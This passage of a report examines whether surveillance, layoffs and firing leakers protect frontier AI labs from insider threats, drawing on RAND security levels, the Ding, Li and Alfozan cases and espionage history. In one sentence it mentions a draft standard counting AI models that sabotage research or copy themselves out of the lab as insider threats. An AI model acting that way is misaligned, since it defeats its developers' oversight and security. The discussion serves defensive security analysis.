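# Do employee surveillance, layoffs and firing leakers protect an AI company's secrets?

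## What is an AI company protecting, and from which insiders?

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Rivals and foreign states want these labs' secrets, which many staff can access as part of their normal work. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a company's systems, premises or information, including contractors. Insider threat is the risk that an insider harms the company, whether deliberately, carelessly or under pressure from someone else.

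AI labs try to protect their secrets by monitoring staff and firing people who leak. Layoffs, whatever the reason for them, also affect which people leave knowing those secrets and how they feel about the company. These practices might make a lab safer, or they might make employees resentful and reluctant to speak up, enough to leave the lab more exposed. The outcome depends partly on what the company wants to protect and which insiders it fears.

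### What there is to lose

Most attention goes to the model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND, an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why they are an attractive target. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and research; RAND cited estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only the far cheaper computing power to run the copy and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring. A state or criminal group that could never have trained the model itself would therefore gain the most.

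The size of the weights helps the defender. They run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, as the think tank IAPS points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. A lab can also keep them on a few servers and let staff use the model through software that makes copying hard.

None of this works for training methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel to the report on weights, deal with the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which comes to nearly a threefold gain each year. Some methods fill tens of thousands of lines of code. Others fit into a few sentences, and the valuable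 ones are not reliably the long ones. Experts at the authors' workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models rest, could escape through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. (Eavesdropping is not a fanciful worry: in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).)

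However, using a stolen method requires chips, data and engineers, so the likely buyers are rival labs and states with their own AI programmes. The method can be worth more to them than the weights of any one model, because it improves every model they train afterwards. A thief without those resources can still sell the method to someone who has them.

Source code falls between the two. A full training pipeline is too long to remember but small enough to copy quickly. Rivals would gain the most from it, along with intruders looking for weaknesses to exploit. The same recipe often exists in code, in documentation and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so securing one version doesn't protect the others. Competitors can time their own launches around leaked product plans, investors can trade on them and journalists can print them, but the plans lose most of their value as secrets on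 the day of the announcement.

Information about safety incidents, such as a model misbehaving badly in testing or an intruder getting into the network, differs from a company's other secrets. Regulators, customers and the public may have the most to gain from knowing it, and the company loses mainly reputation if it gets out. An attacker could still use the details of any weakness the company has not yet fixed, and a rival could use the embarrassment. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies invest too little in security because they bear only a fraction of the potential harm when someone compromises their systems. Companies probably protect information about embarrassing incidents too much, because disclosure harms mainly them and benefits mainly outsiders.

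### Five kinds of insider

The thief takes information for personal gain, whether to sell it, start a company with it, or bring it to a new employer.

A recruited or coerced agent acts for somebody else. RAND lists bribery, extortion and the placing of candidates whom an adversary has trained before they apply for the job. It also notes that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for and can choose a cause to suit the target. A recruiter can pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks the lab too secretive, or as someone trying to slow AI down to an employee who thinks it is advancing too fast. Opposition to American policy in Central America led Ana Montes to spy for Cuba inside US intelligence, which she did for well over a decade. Coercion can begin with a trivial favour, such as copying one file. The target then learns that this was a serious offence and that the recruiter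 will report it unless the favours continue.

RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to careless employees who mean no harm. Carelessness is a worse problem for training methods, because an employee can reveal them just by talking. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence (spying that works through people rather than machines) as the top threat, and much of their concern was about staff who say too much at conferences and social events. A skilled stranger can steer a friendly technical conversation towards the detail they want, and the researcher may never notice. Former employees may not realise that something they know is a company secret.

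Other insiders leak, which means they disclose company information without authorisation, usually to the press or the public. They may do it out of anger or vanity, to win an argument inside the company, or because they believe people ought to know.

A whistleblower discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, and the law protects some of these disclosures. Whistleblowers who use the company's own channels don't disclose secrets outside it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count whistleblower protection as a security measure because it lets people report security problems, including abuses by other insiders, without fear of reprisal. They include it in their benchmark for the second of five levels, alongside security training and procedures for departing staff.

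A single act can easily be more than one of theft, espionage, leaking and whistleblowing, because in everyday use each word describes a different feature of an act. Theft is taking the company's information for gain. Espionage is gathering secrets for a foreign state or a competitor. A leak is a disclosure made without permission. Whether a disclosure is whistleblowing depends on what it reveals and who receives it.

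An engineer might send out an internal document about a failed safety test, with an appendix on how the lab trained the model. If it goes to a newspaper, that is a leak, and quite possibly whistleblowing as well. If it goes to a regulator, it looks more like plain whistleblowing, although the appendix may be more than the regulator needed. If the engineer takes it to a job at a rival, it is theft. If a journalist who receives it turns out to work for a foreign intelligence service, the engineer has assisted in espionage while believing it was whistleblowing. If the email program filled in the wrong address, it was an accident. In every case, the company's logs may contain the same record of one person sending one file. Any measure that reacts only to the message will therefore catch people the company should thank as well as people it should prosecute.

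### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* also introduced the scale the field uses for how secure a lab is. The team interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, senior staff of frontier AI companies and two insider-threat specialists. It listed 38 ways an attacker could get a lab's weights, sorted attackers into five classes by resources, and defined for each class a security level (SL) that would probably stop it.

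| Level | Attackers whom the system should stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
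| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The threat model first includes insiders at SL3. RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2 but leaves them out of that level's threat model, so a lab could meet every SL2 requirement and still have little to stop a disgruntled researcher. SL3 adds a formal insider-threat programme, reduces the number of people with access to the weights and puts software between those people and the files. Some experts insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity, and SL5 adds supervision of everyone who enters the place where the weights are kept.

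RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in one class because defending against either costs about the same, though the defences differ. An insider recruited by a major state belongs in a higher class because they have both an employee's access and a government's money. RAND does not claim that SL3 would stop such a person.

These benchmarks are experts' judgements about what they expect to work, and RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Others have since treated them as the beginnings of a standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose participants include security staff from several labs, wants frontier labs to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sorts staff into five tiers of sensitivity. Vetting ranges from baseline checks in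 the lowest tier to interviews with the employee and with references in the highest, and monitoring is more intensive in the higher tiers. The task force considers this about as close to a government security clearance as a private company can get, but leaves open whether it is close enough. It also counts AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab as a distinct form of insider threat, but puts off specific defences to a later version.

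Progress has been faster on the technical side. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". By August 2026 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) held that proven technology was already enough to build SL5 data centres for running trained models. That finding does not cover the offices where researchers develop new models, and the 2026 report on training methods is much less optimistic about those. Its main remedy is compartmentation, giving each person access only to the information their work requires. At the highest level, the report considers travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site. Official guidance has so far started with the machines. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, leaves personnel to a separate effort.

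RAND bases its security levels on the attacks that measures block. It also considers the effect on staff, and at SL4 and SL5 the experts argued most about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and culture. But RAND treats this damage as something a company accepts in exchange for security. The damage could also make the company less secure, if measures against insiders give more of them a reason to do harm.

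### A simple model of the choice

A small piece of arithmetic makes that possibility easier to think about. It is an illustration and not a measurement: nobody has estimated these quantities for an AI lab, and the units are arbitrary. Suppose that a person breaks the rules if

b + g > p × S

where b is what the person gains by it (money, a better job, the satisfaction of informing the public), g is the person's grievance against the company, p is the chance, as the person sees it, that the company will catch them, and S is what that would cost them. Deterrence, which means preventing an act by making people expect to be caught and punished, works on the right-hand side.

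Ana Montes's recruiters would have looked for g in her. Here are two less dramatic examples, an employee who is strongly tempted and one who is hardly tempted at all, with S at 100 for both.

| Employee and situation | b | g | p | b + g | p × S | Breaks the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted, little monitoring | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Tempted, more monitoring, no resentment | 10 | 0 | 0.15 | 10 | 15 | No |
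| Tempted, more monitoring, resentment | 10 | 8 | 0.15 | 18 | 15 | Yes |
| Loyal, little monitoring | 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Loyal, slightly more monitoring, resentment | 2 | 8 | 0.08 | 10 | 8 | Yes |

Monitoring stops the tempted employee if it causes no resentment. If it does cause resentment, the right side rises by 10 and the left by 8, which narrows the gap from 5 to 3 but doesn't close it, so the employee still breaks the rules. The loyal employee's case is more worrying. Here the right side rises by only 3 while the left rises by 8, so monitoring leads someone who was following the rules to break them. The harm comes from monitoring that is intrusive enough to cause resentment but too weak to deter. If it had raised p to 0.15 for the loyal employee too, they would have kept following the rules despite their resentment (10 < 15).

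Most employees presumably have little to gain from betraying their employer, so a measure that deters a few tempted people but makes many loyal ones resentful could leave the company worse off.

The model leaves a lot out. Careless employees don't weigh the consequences, so p and S have little effect on them. For someone being blackmailed, b includes escaping whatever the blackmailer has threatened. The inequality also predicts only whether a person breaks a rule, not whether the breach does any damage, so a rise in S that deters a thief may deter a whistleblower just as much.

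Still, the inequality helps show what each measure changes. Monitoring is meant to raise p. Firing leakers is meant to raise S, and perhaps p as well if colleagues conclude that the company can find leakers. Layoffs may raise g among those who stay, and they lower S for anyone who expects to lose the job anyway. Restricting access lowers b, because insiders gain less from betraying a company when the valuable files are out of reach. The net effect of each measure depends on which side of the inequality it changes more.

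## Which insiders have harmed AI companies, and how were they found?

Few cases are public. A jury has convicted a former Google engineer, xAI has sued one of its own former engineers, and US prosecutors have charged an engineer at OpenAI. Neither of the last two cases has produced a verdict, so the claims against those men remain allegations.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centres where the company trains and runs large AI models. Google let only some employees see the sensitive documents about this work, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, and Ding had access because of his job. Google called him a junior employee when prosecutors announced the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

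Between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, Ding uploaded company documents to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. More than 2,000 of those pages contained trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The secrets covered the design of Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer for training models, but not the weights of any model.

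He seems to have wanted a bigger career. The Wire China, using trial evidence, traced his contact with a recruiter in China back to August 2020. The recruiter introduced him to six companies, with little success. In May 2022 he spoke to the chairman of a Beijing startup, Rongshu Lianzhi, and made his first uploads the same month. In June Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer, at about $14,000 a month. He left that job the following April and, while still working for Google, founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build computing clusters for AI.

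The chairman once asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding replied that they applied to the documents but not to what a person knew after leaving the job. This view of the law suited Ding, but it does reflect a practical difficulty for Google, because a talk to engineers in Beijing might not have left records as his uploads did.

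Google logged employees' file transfers, including Ding's uploads, and ran software meant to catch confidential data leaving the company, but nobody acted on the uploads for a year and a half. In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed 66 files that he had uploaded, some with information about other employees, and wondered whether he was planning to leave and take colleagues with him. An investigator interviewed him by video on 8 December. Ding denied having or wanting another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator did not know about the other 14,000 pages and closed the case.

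The interview may have made things worse. The US Department of Justice says that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he did this after promising that he no longer had any such files.

Three days after the resignation, Google's security staff received a tip that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. They then found the rest of the uploads in the activity logs from his work laptop. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before a flight he had booked to Beijing.

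At trial, Ding's lawyers said the files were personal notes to help him remember his work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone, or even that he had opened the files after uploading them. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would benefit one.

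Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions in August 2026 but let the theft convictions stand, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The espionage convictions failed because the evidence that Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme and sought business from state-controlled bodies came from the autumn of 2023, months after the uploads that prosecutors had presented as the theft. By then, the judge wrote, Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In an earlier order, Chhabria had found overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported.

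On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

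### Xuechen Li at xAI

Xuechen Li was one of the first engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. In August 2025 xAI sued him, alleging that he stole trade secrets about Grok to take to a new job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares and abruptly quit three days later. When xAI confronted him, he allegedly admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken company secrets and tried to hide it.

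That would be strong evidence if xAI's description is accurate, but it became public through xAI's own complaint against Li. xAI accused him of taking its "entire code base". At a hearing in early September 2025, his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order but objected that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself. By then he was also under criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

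As of February 2026, a court had issued a restraining order against him and the FBI was still investigating, but he had not been convicted. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer whose comments appear on the website of the law firm Beck Reed Riden, said prosecutors could use any answers he gave in the civil case. If he refused to answer, she said, xAI could ask the court to draw conclusions from his silence.

xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that it had poached employees and encouraged them to bring confidential information with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without leave to amend it. Asking a new hire to talk about past work, she held, does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and does not clear Li. It does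 show how little a company can do in court about the ordinary movement of knowledge between labs. A new employer may ask about past work, and if the new employee says too much, the old employer has to prove more than that the conversation took place.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked at Meta, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the complaint against him. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a San Francisco conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. The staff concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier.

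Alfozan had no permission to enter the room or attend its meetings, but camera footage showed him near it on several dates before the discovery. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises more of the complaint. Before the installation, he allegedly used a workplace software tool to ask about OpenAI's meeting rooms, its calendars and where its leaders worked. On 5 October, when the company already knew about the recorder, he allegedly entered the room and looked at where it had been. The same day, security staff found his bag unattended in another room, with his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder inside.

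He was charged with intercepting spoken communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, not with espionage or theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors brought up a foreign government a few days later, when they asked a judge to keep him in custody. They argued that he had Saudi backing and might flee, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026). They also alleged that his wife and infant son had already left for Saudi Arabia on tickets bought by a Saudi military official, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

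According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, Alfozan was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. He had also allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The possible motives are a job offer and work for a state, but prosecutors have yet to prove either.

*OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reported that in late November prosecutors also alleged that Alfozan had uploaded files to the storage service Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. If so, he did more than record meetings, and the public learned about the uploads and photographs because somebody found the recorder. OpenAI may have known about the files sooner.

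Alfozan's lawyer has said that Alfozan "came to the US with a dream" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*). *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that Alfozan was out on bond by 25 November and that his lawyer looked forward to defending the case. He is presumed innocent. His case is separate from OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that October.

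Like any OpenAI engineer, Alfozan could probably see a lot that his work did not require. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read the details of unrelated projects. Some employees had warned management about security for years. The repository's size used to offer some protection because a person could get lost in it, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one contains no model weights. Prosecutors have not publicly tied this repository to the charge.

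### Applicants with false identities

Ding, Li and Alfozan all worked under their own names, but Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its 2026 share offering that people seek jobs under false identities. RAND had already listed planting job candidates among the ways an adversary could get inside a lab.

A risk disclosure to investors is weaker evidence than a court case, because companies write these disclosures partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits and so have a reason to mention anything plausible. Trying to get a job is also not theft, and a fake applicant whom the company rejects never becomes an insider. The applicants who matter most are the fake ones the company hires without noticing.

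### What gave them away

| Person and company | Standing in December 2026 | Motive | Access | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Convicted of trade-secret theft, appealing; espionage convictions thrown out | His own startup and a bigger career | Restricted documents that he used in his work | A tip, which led Google to review its logs |
| Li, xAI | Sued by xAI; under FBI investigation in February 2026 | Allegedly, a move to OpenAI | Code, as an early engineer | Trigger unclear; xAI confronted him |
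| Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged and out on bond | Allegedly, a Saudi venture and state backing | The building, but no permission for the room | Staff found the recorder, by a sweep or by chance; cameras pointed to him |

Logs and cameras worked best once someone had a reason to check them. Google could reconstruct 19 months of Ding's activity within days of the tip, and OpenAI had footage to check once the recorder was found. Before the tip, an internal alert had led Google to 66 files, and the matter ended with a signed promise. An OpenAI spokesperson told AsiaOne that the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". The recorder was found quickly, within about two days, but it is unclear whether staff were searching the room or came across it by chance, so the programme may not deserve the credit.

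Ding was also unusually easy to notice because he advertised his experience with Google's systems on a stage in Beijing. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that people in other cases had behaved similarly, but less blatantly. A thief who took the same files but didn't need investors would have given nobody a reason to send a tip.

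We therefore can't tell from these cases how common such theft is. Nobody can count undetected thefts, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about the ones they detect. If, for illustration, companies detected half of all thefts and half of those became public, three public cases would imply about 12 in all. If each share were one in ten, three would imply about 300. We also can't tell what share of insiders who steal are exposed by logs, searches or tips, because the table leaves out everyone whom all of these missed.

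Grievance is also missing from the table. Nobody has alleged that Ding, Li or Alfozan acted because their employer watched them too closely or treated them badly. In the previous section's inequality, the known and alleged motives belong to b, what the person stands to gain, and not to g. This is some evidence that resentment isn't necessary for serious theft. It is much weaker evidence about whether resentment causes other breaches, because such cases reach court when someone takes valuable information for a rival, a startup or a foreign power, while an angry employee who talks to a reporter is more likely to be fired than put on trial.

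### Would monitoring, firing or layoffs have prevented them?

Faster review of Ding's activity could have limited the damage. He uploaded 129 files on 21 May 2022. Had Google stopped him the next day, it would have protected more than 1,100 of the 1,255 documents. But by the end of July he had taken 55 of the 105 trade secrets that prosecutors eventually listed, so a review every three months might have come too late for about half of them. Google could have used the information it already collected about its staff, by reviewing it promptly and checking the logs before accepting Ding's word in December 2023.

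Public accounts of Li's case leave out the details needed to tell whether surveillance helped. A company can use a log to show that someone copied its code, which can help it get a restraining order, but by then the copy exists. Software that blocks the transfer would protect the code better.

Computer monitoring would have been less likely to detect a recorder in a meeting room, since the recorder needn't touch the company's network. The alleged questions about rooms and calendars might have raised suspicion, but employees of a large company presumably ask where meetings are all the time. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter control over employees' access to sensitive information. Alfozan already had no permission to use the room. If the complaint is right, he went in anyway,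 and a locked door would have been more useful than a rule.

The threat of dismissal does little to deter people who already want to leave. Ding had his own company to go to, Li had resigned before xAI sued him, and a prince or princess had allegedly offered Alfozan work. Prison is a more serious threat, and Ding was aware of it. During his fundraising tour he told a colleague that he wouldn't dare return to the United States for some time, but he continued the tour and did return. Firing someone else for talking to the press would hardly have changed his mind.

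Layoffs would have helped only if Google had happened to dismiss Ding before May 2022. A later layoff would have ended his access, but he would have kept the files he had already taken.

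## How does a trusted employee become a security risk?

Most insiders who harm their employer seem to start out loyal, which limits what vetting can achieve. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years when he made his first uploads. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen began spying for Moscow three years after his background investigation, and the US Navy analyst Jonathan Pollard began spying five years after his last check, according to *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006).

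### The critical path

Investigators often use the critical-path model to explain how a trusted employee becomes a security risk. Shaw and Sellers set it out in a CIA journal, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015). CREST, a British research centre on security threats, says discussions of insider risk have often drawn on the model since. The model describes four kinds of trouble that tend to build up, in roughly the same order, before a harmful act.

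The path starts with a predisposition the person brings to the job, such as an illness or addiction that affects judgement, trouble getting on with people, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people who want the employer's secrets. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol. Shaw and Sellers also count travel to, or emigration from, places linked to an adversary as a predisposition. That would be a poor warning sign at a frontier lab, where many researchers grew up abroad.

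Stress then acts on the predisposition. It can come from bereavement, debt, a bad performance review or even a welcome event. Michael Peri, a US Army signals specialist, fled to East Germany with a laptop and military secrets the day before he was due to give a presentation for a "Soldier of the Month" award. Band and colleagues explain that he felt overworked and unappreciated and was terrified of public speaking. His superiors did not know how frightened he was.

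The employee then starts to behave in worrying ways, such as missing work, arguing with colleagues or violating security rules. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 80% of offenders had come to their organisation's attention for such behaviour before they acted.

The organisation then responds badly, by doing too little or too much. The US Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge Chelsea Manning and psychological advice against deploying her, and she later gave WikiLeaks a huge number of classified files. At the other extreme, a company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' communications, and several years later he hacked into its systems. After his capture, he said the security staff had humiliated him when they threw him out. Dismissing an employee doesn't necessarily end the risk. Shaw and Sellers attribute more than 80% of sabotage incidents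 in one study of critical infrastructure to dismissed employees.

Insiders usually prepare before they do harm, and other people often notice. In a study of insider attacks on financial companies, someone else knew specifics of the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases, most often a co-worker.

Few employees go through all of these stages, and those who do can still turn back. A good manager may help, or the source of stress may go away.

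### Why the model cannot give a probability

Shaw and Sellers drew on spies such as Hanssen and Ana Montes, the leakers Manning and Edward Snowden, two men who shot colleagues at military bases, and people who sabotaged computer systems. They also applied the model to Benedict Arnold, the American general who changed sides in 1780. They chose only people who had done serious harm.

We can learn from such cases what share of offenders showed a warning sign, but a security team needs to know what share of people with the sign will offend, which can be very different. As an invented example, suppose that a lab employs 5,000 people, five of whom will steal something important, and that 80% of the thieves and 10% of everyone else show a warning sign in a given year. The lab would then flag four thieves and about 500 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of those flagged would be thieves. The same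 problem arises with any rare crime. If the lab treats everyone it flags as a suspect, it gives about 500 honest employees a grievance.

Some of the signs may barely distinguish offenders from other employees. Shaw and Sellers cite a finding that 92% of insiders who gave secrets to a foreign government had first had at least one negative experience at work, such as a poor review, a stressful environment or interpersonal problems. Most people who never betrayed anyone have probably had one of those too.

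The sample also leaves out insiders who were never caught, and they probably gave fewer signs. Once someone is exposed as a spy, investigators search their life for clues that nobody would have looked for in a colleague's life.

Shaw and Sellers write that the science "remains in its infancy" and that its ability to predict who will do harm is not well established. They offer the model as a way to decide which questions to ask about someone who has already come to attention, and it seems useful for that.

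The model's developers have since turned it into a score. In a pilot, employees with clean records averaged about 15 points, people referred for investigation 27, and known offenders 52. The groups ranked in the expected order, but investigators had presumably searched the offenders' lives more thoroughly than the others', and each problem found raises a person's score. A better test would score people first and then wait to see who offends. Saddiqa et al. (2025) reviewed the research on insider threats and still found gaps and a need for stronger theory.

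### How discipline and trust can backfire

Band and colleagues looked more closely at the organisation's role. They used system dynamics, a method for mapping how causes feed back on one another, to compare 30 cases of computer sabotage with nine of espionage. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, while a balancing loop counteracts it.

In one model of insider sabotage, disgruntlement grows out of unmet expectations. An employee gets used to something, such as status or unrestricted use of the company's systems, and then loses it. One man had built a manufacturer's original computer network. The company demoted him after conflicts with colleagues, including a physical confrontation, and then chose others to lead a big expansion of the network. He planted a program that deleted the software the factories ran on. The damage cost more than $10 million, and the company laid off 80 people.

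Some insiders became disgruntled when their employer suddenly enforced rules it had previously exempted them from. This matters for AI labs because several of them began with the habits of a university department and tightened security as their secrets became more valuable. A researcher who could once read everything may experience the new restrictions as a loss, even if they are reasonable.

Disgruntled employees break rules, and the organisation punishes them. Band and colleagues identify three things that can happen next:

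- The employee sees that the organisation is paying attention and behaves better. This is the balancing loop that managers hope for.
- The punishment adds to the employee's stress and anger, which leads to more violations and more punishment. This loop is reinforcing.
- The employee carries on but hides it better. Managers see fewer violations and conclude that the punishment worked.

Ignoring small violations also carries a risk, because an employee who gets away with them may try larger ones. The FBI found a password-cracking program on Hanssen's computer but accepted his explanation that he needed it to install a printer, and took no action.

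In the inequality from the first section, a reprimand raises both p, the employee's perceived chance of getting caught, and g, the grievance. Which rises more presumably depends on the person and on whether they consider the reprimand fair. Band and colleagues' diagrams show the direction of each influence but not its strength, so they can't settle this question. The monitoring experiments discussed later give firmer evidence.

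The same study describes a "trust trap", in which managers who trust their staff check on them less and so find fewer problems. The risk then seems lower, and their trust grows. The loop can continue until the damage is too large to miss.

One of the saboteurs was the lead developer of software that his organisation depended on, and he kept the only copy of the source code. His managers didn't ask for backups because they thought asking would show distrust. When new managers did ask, he refused. A month after learning that he faced demotion, he wiped his laptop and quit. The police found an encrypted copy at his home, but he took another four months to hand over the passphrase.

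Hanssen benefited from the same kind of trust. The FBI's case system recorded every search he made, including searches for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him, but nobody reviewed the records until he was already under suspicion. More recently, Google's logs of Ding's uploads also went unread, though we don't know that trust was the reason.

The trap is especially dangerous for AI companies because so few thefts from them are public. A lab that has never caught a thief may have none, or may not have looked for them. Managers can avoid the trap without becoming suspicious of anyone by making checks routine for all employees, however much they trust them. For example, asking a developer to hand over backups isn't an insult if every developer has to do it.

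### Ames and Angleton

The CIA has erred badly in both directions. Aldrich Ames, an officer who sold Moscow the names of Soviet citizens spying for the United States, showed warning signs for years. Band and colleagues recount that he left classified information on a New York subway train and top-secret communications equipment unsecured in his office. In Mexico City he got into a drunken argument with a Cuban official at a diplomatic reception, and after a traffic accident he was too drunk to answer police questions. A supervisor recommended that he be assessed for alcohol abuse. Ames had one counselling session, where he denied having a problem, and nobody told his next supervisors about the recommendation.

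Meanwhile, a divorce and new debts left him short of money. He later told congressional investigators that this financial pressure first led him to consider espionage between December 1984 and February 1985. He began spying in spring 1985 and continued until his arrest in 1994. Moscow executed several of the people he betrayed.

Ames's drinking, divorce and debt weren't enough to identify him as a spy, because a lot of CIA officers had similar problems. He said he was known for taking long, drunken lunches with a group of people, who presumably weren't spies. A much better clue came later, when he paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary. In the early years, letting an officer with a serious drinking problem keep handling secrets was a bigger failure by the CIA than not identifying him as a spy. It could have dealt with the drinking without suspecting him of spying.

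James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, wrongly suspected loyal officers of spying for the Soviets. In 1961 a KGB officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, defected and warned that the Soviets had a mole in the agency. Golitsyn thought the man had served in Germany and had a surname beginning with K. Peter Karlow, who had lost a leg in the Second World War, fit this description, and the CIA forced him out in 1963. Richard Kovich, whose surname also began with K, stopped getting promotions. The agency also suspected Paul Garbler, its first station chief in Moscow, and his career stalled. It imprisoned another defector, Yuri Nosenko, for more than three years because Angleton's staff and others thought Moscow had sent him to mislead them.

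The hunt never found a mole among the CIA's officers. In 1980 Congress passed a law allowing the agency to compensate people whose careers the hunt had damaged. By many accounts, the episode left the CIA reluctant to suspect its own staff, which would have helped Ames.

False suspicion can also protect the guilty more directly. While Hanssen was spying, the FBI investigated an innocent CIA officer for what Hanssen had done. Hanssen followed the case in the FBI's files, and the mistake made him bolder.

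An AI company can't imprison anyone, and its employees can leave more easily than Angleton's victims could. This limits the harm a false accusation does to the employee but increases the harm to the company. A wrongly accused researcher has good reason to dislike their employer and may soon take years of know-how to a rival.

### Treating people better

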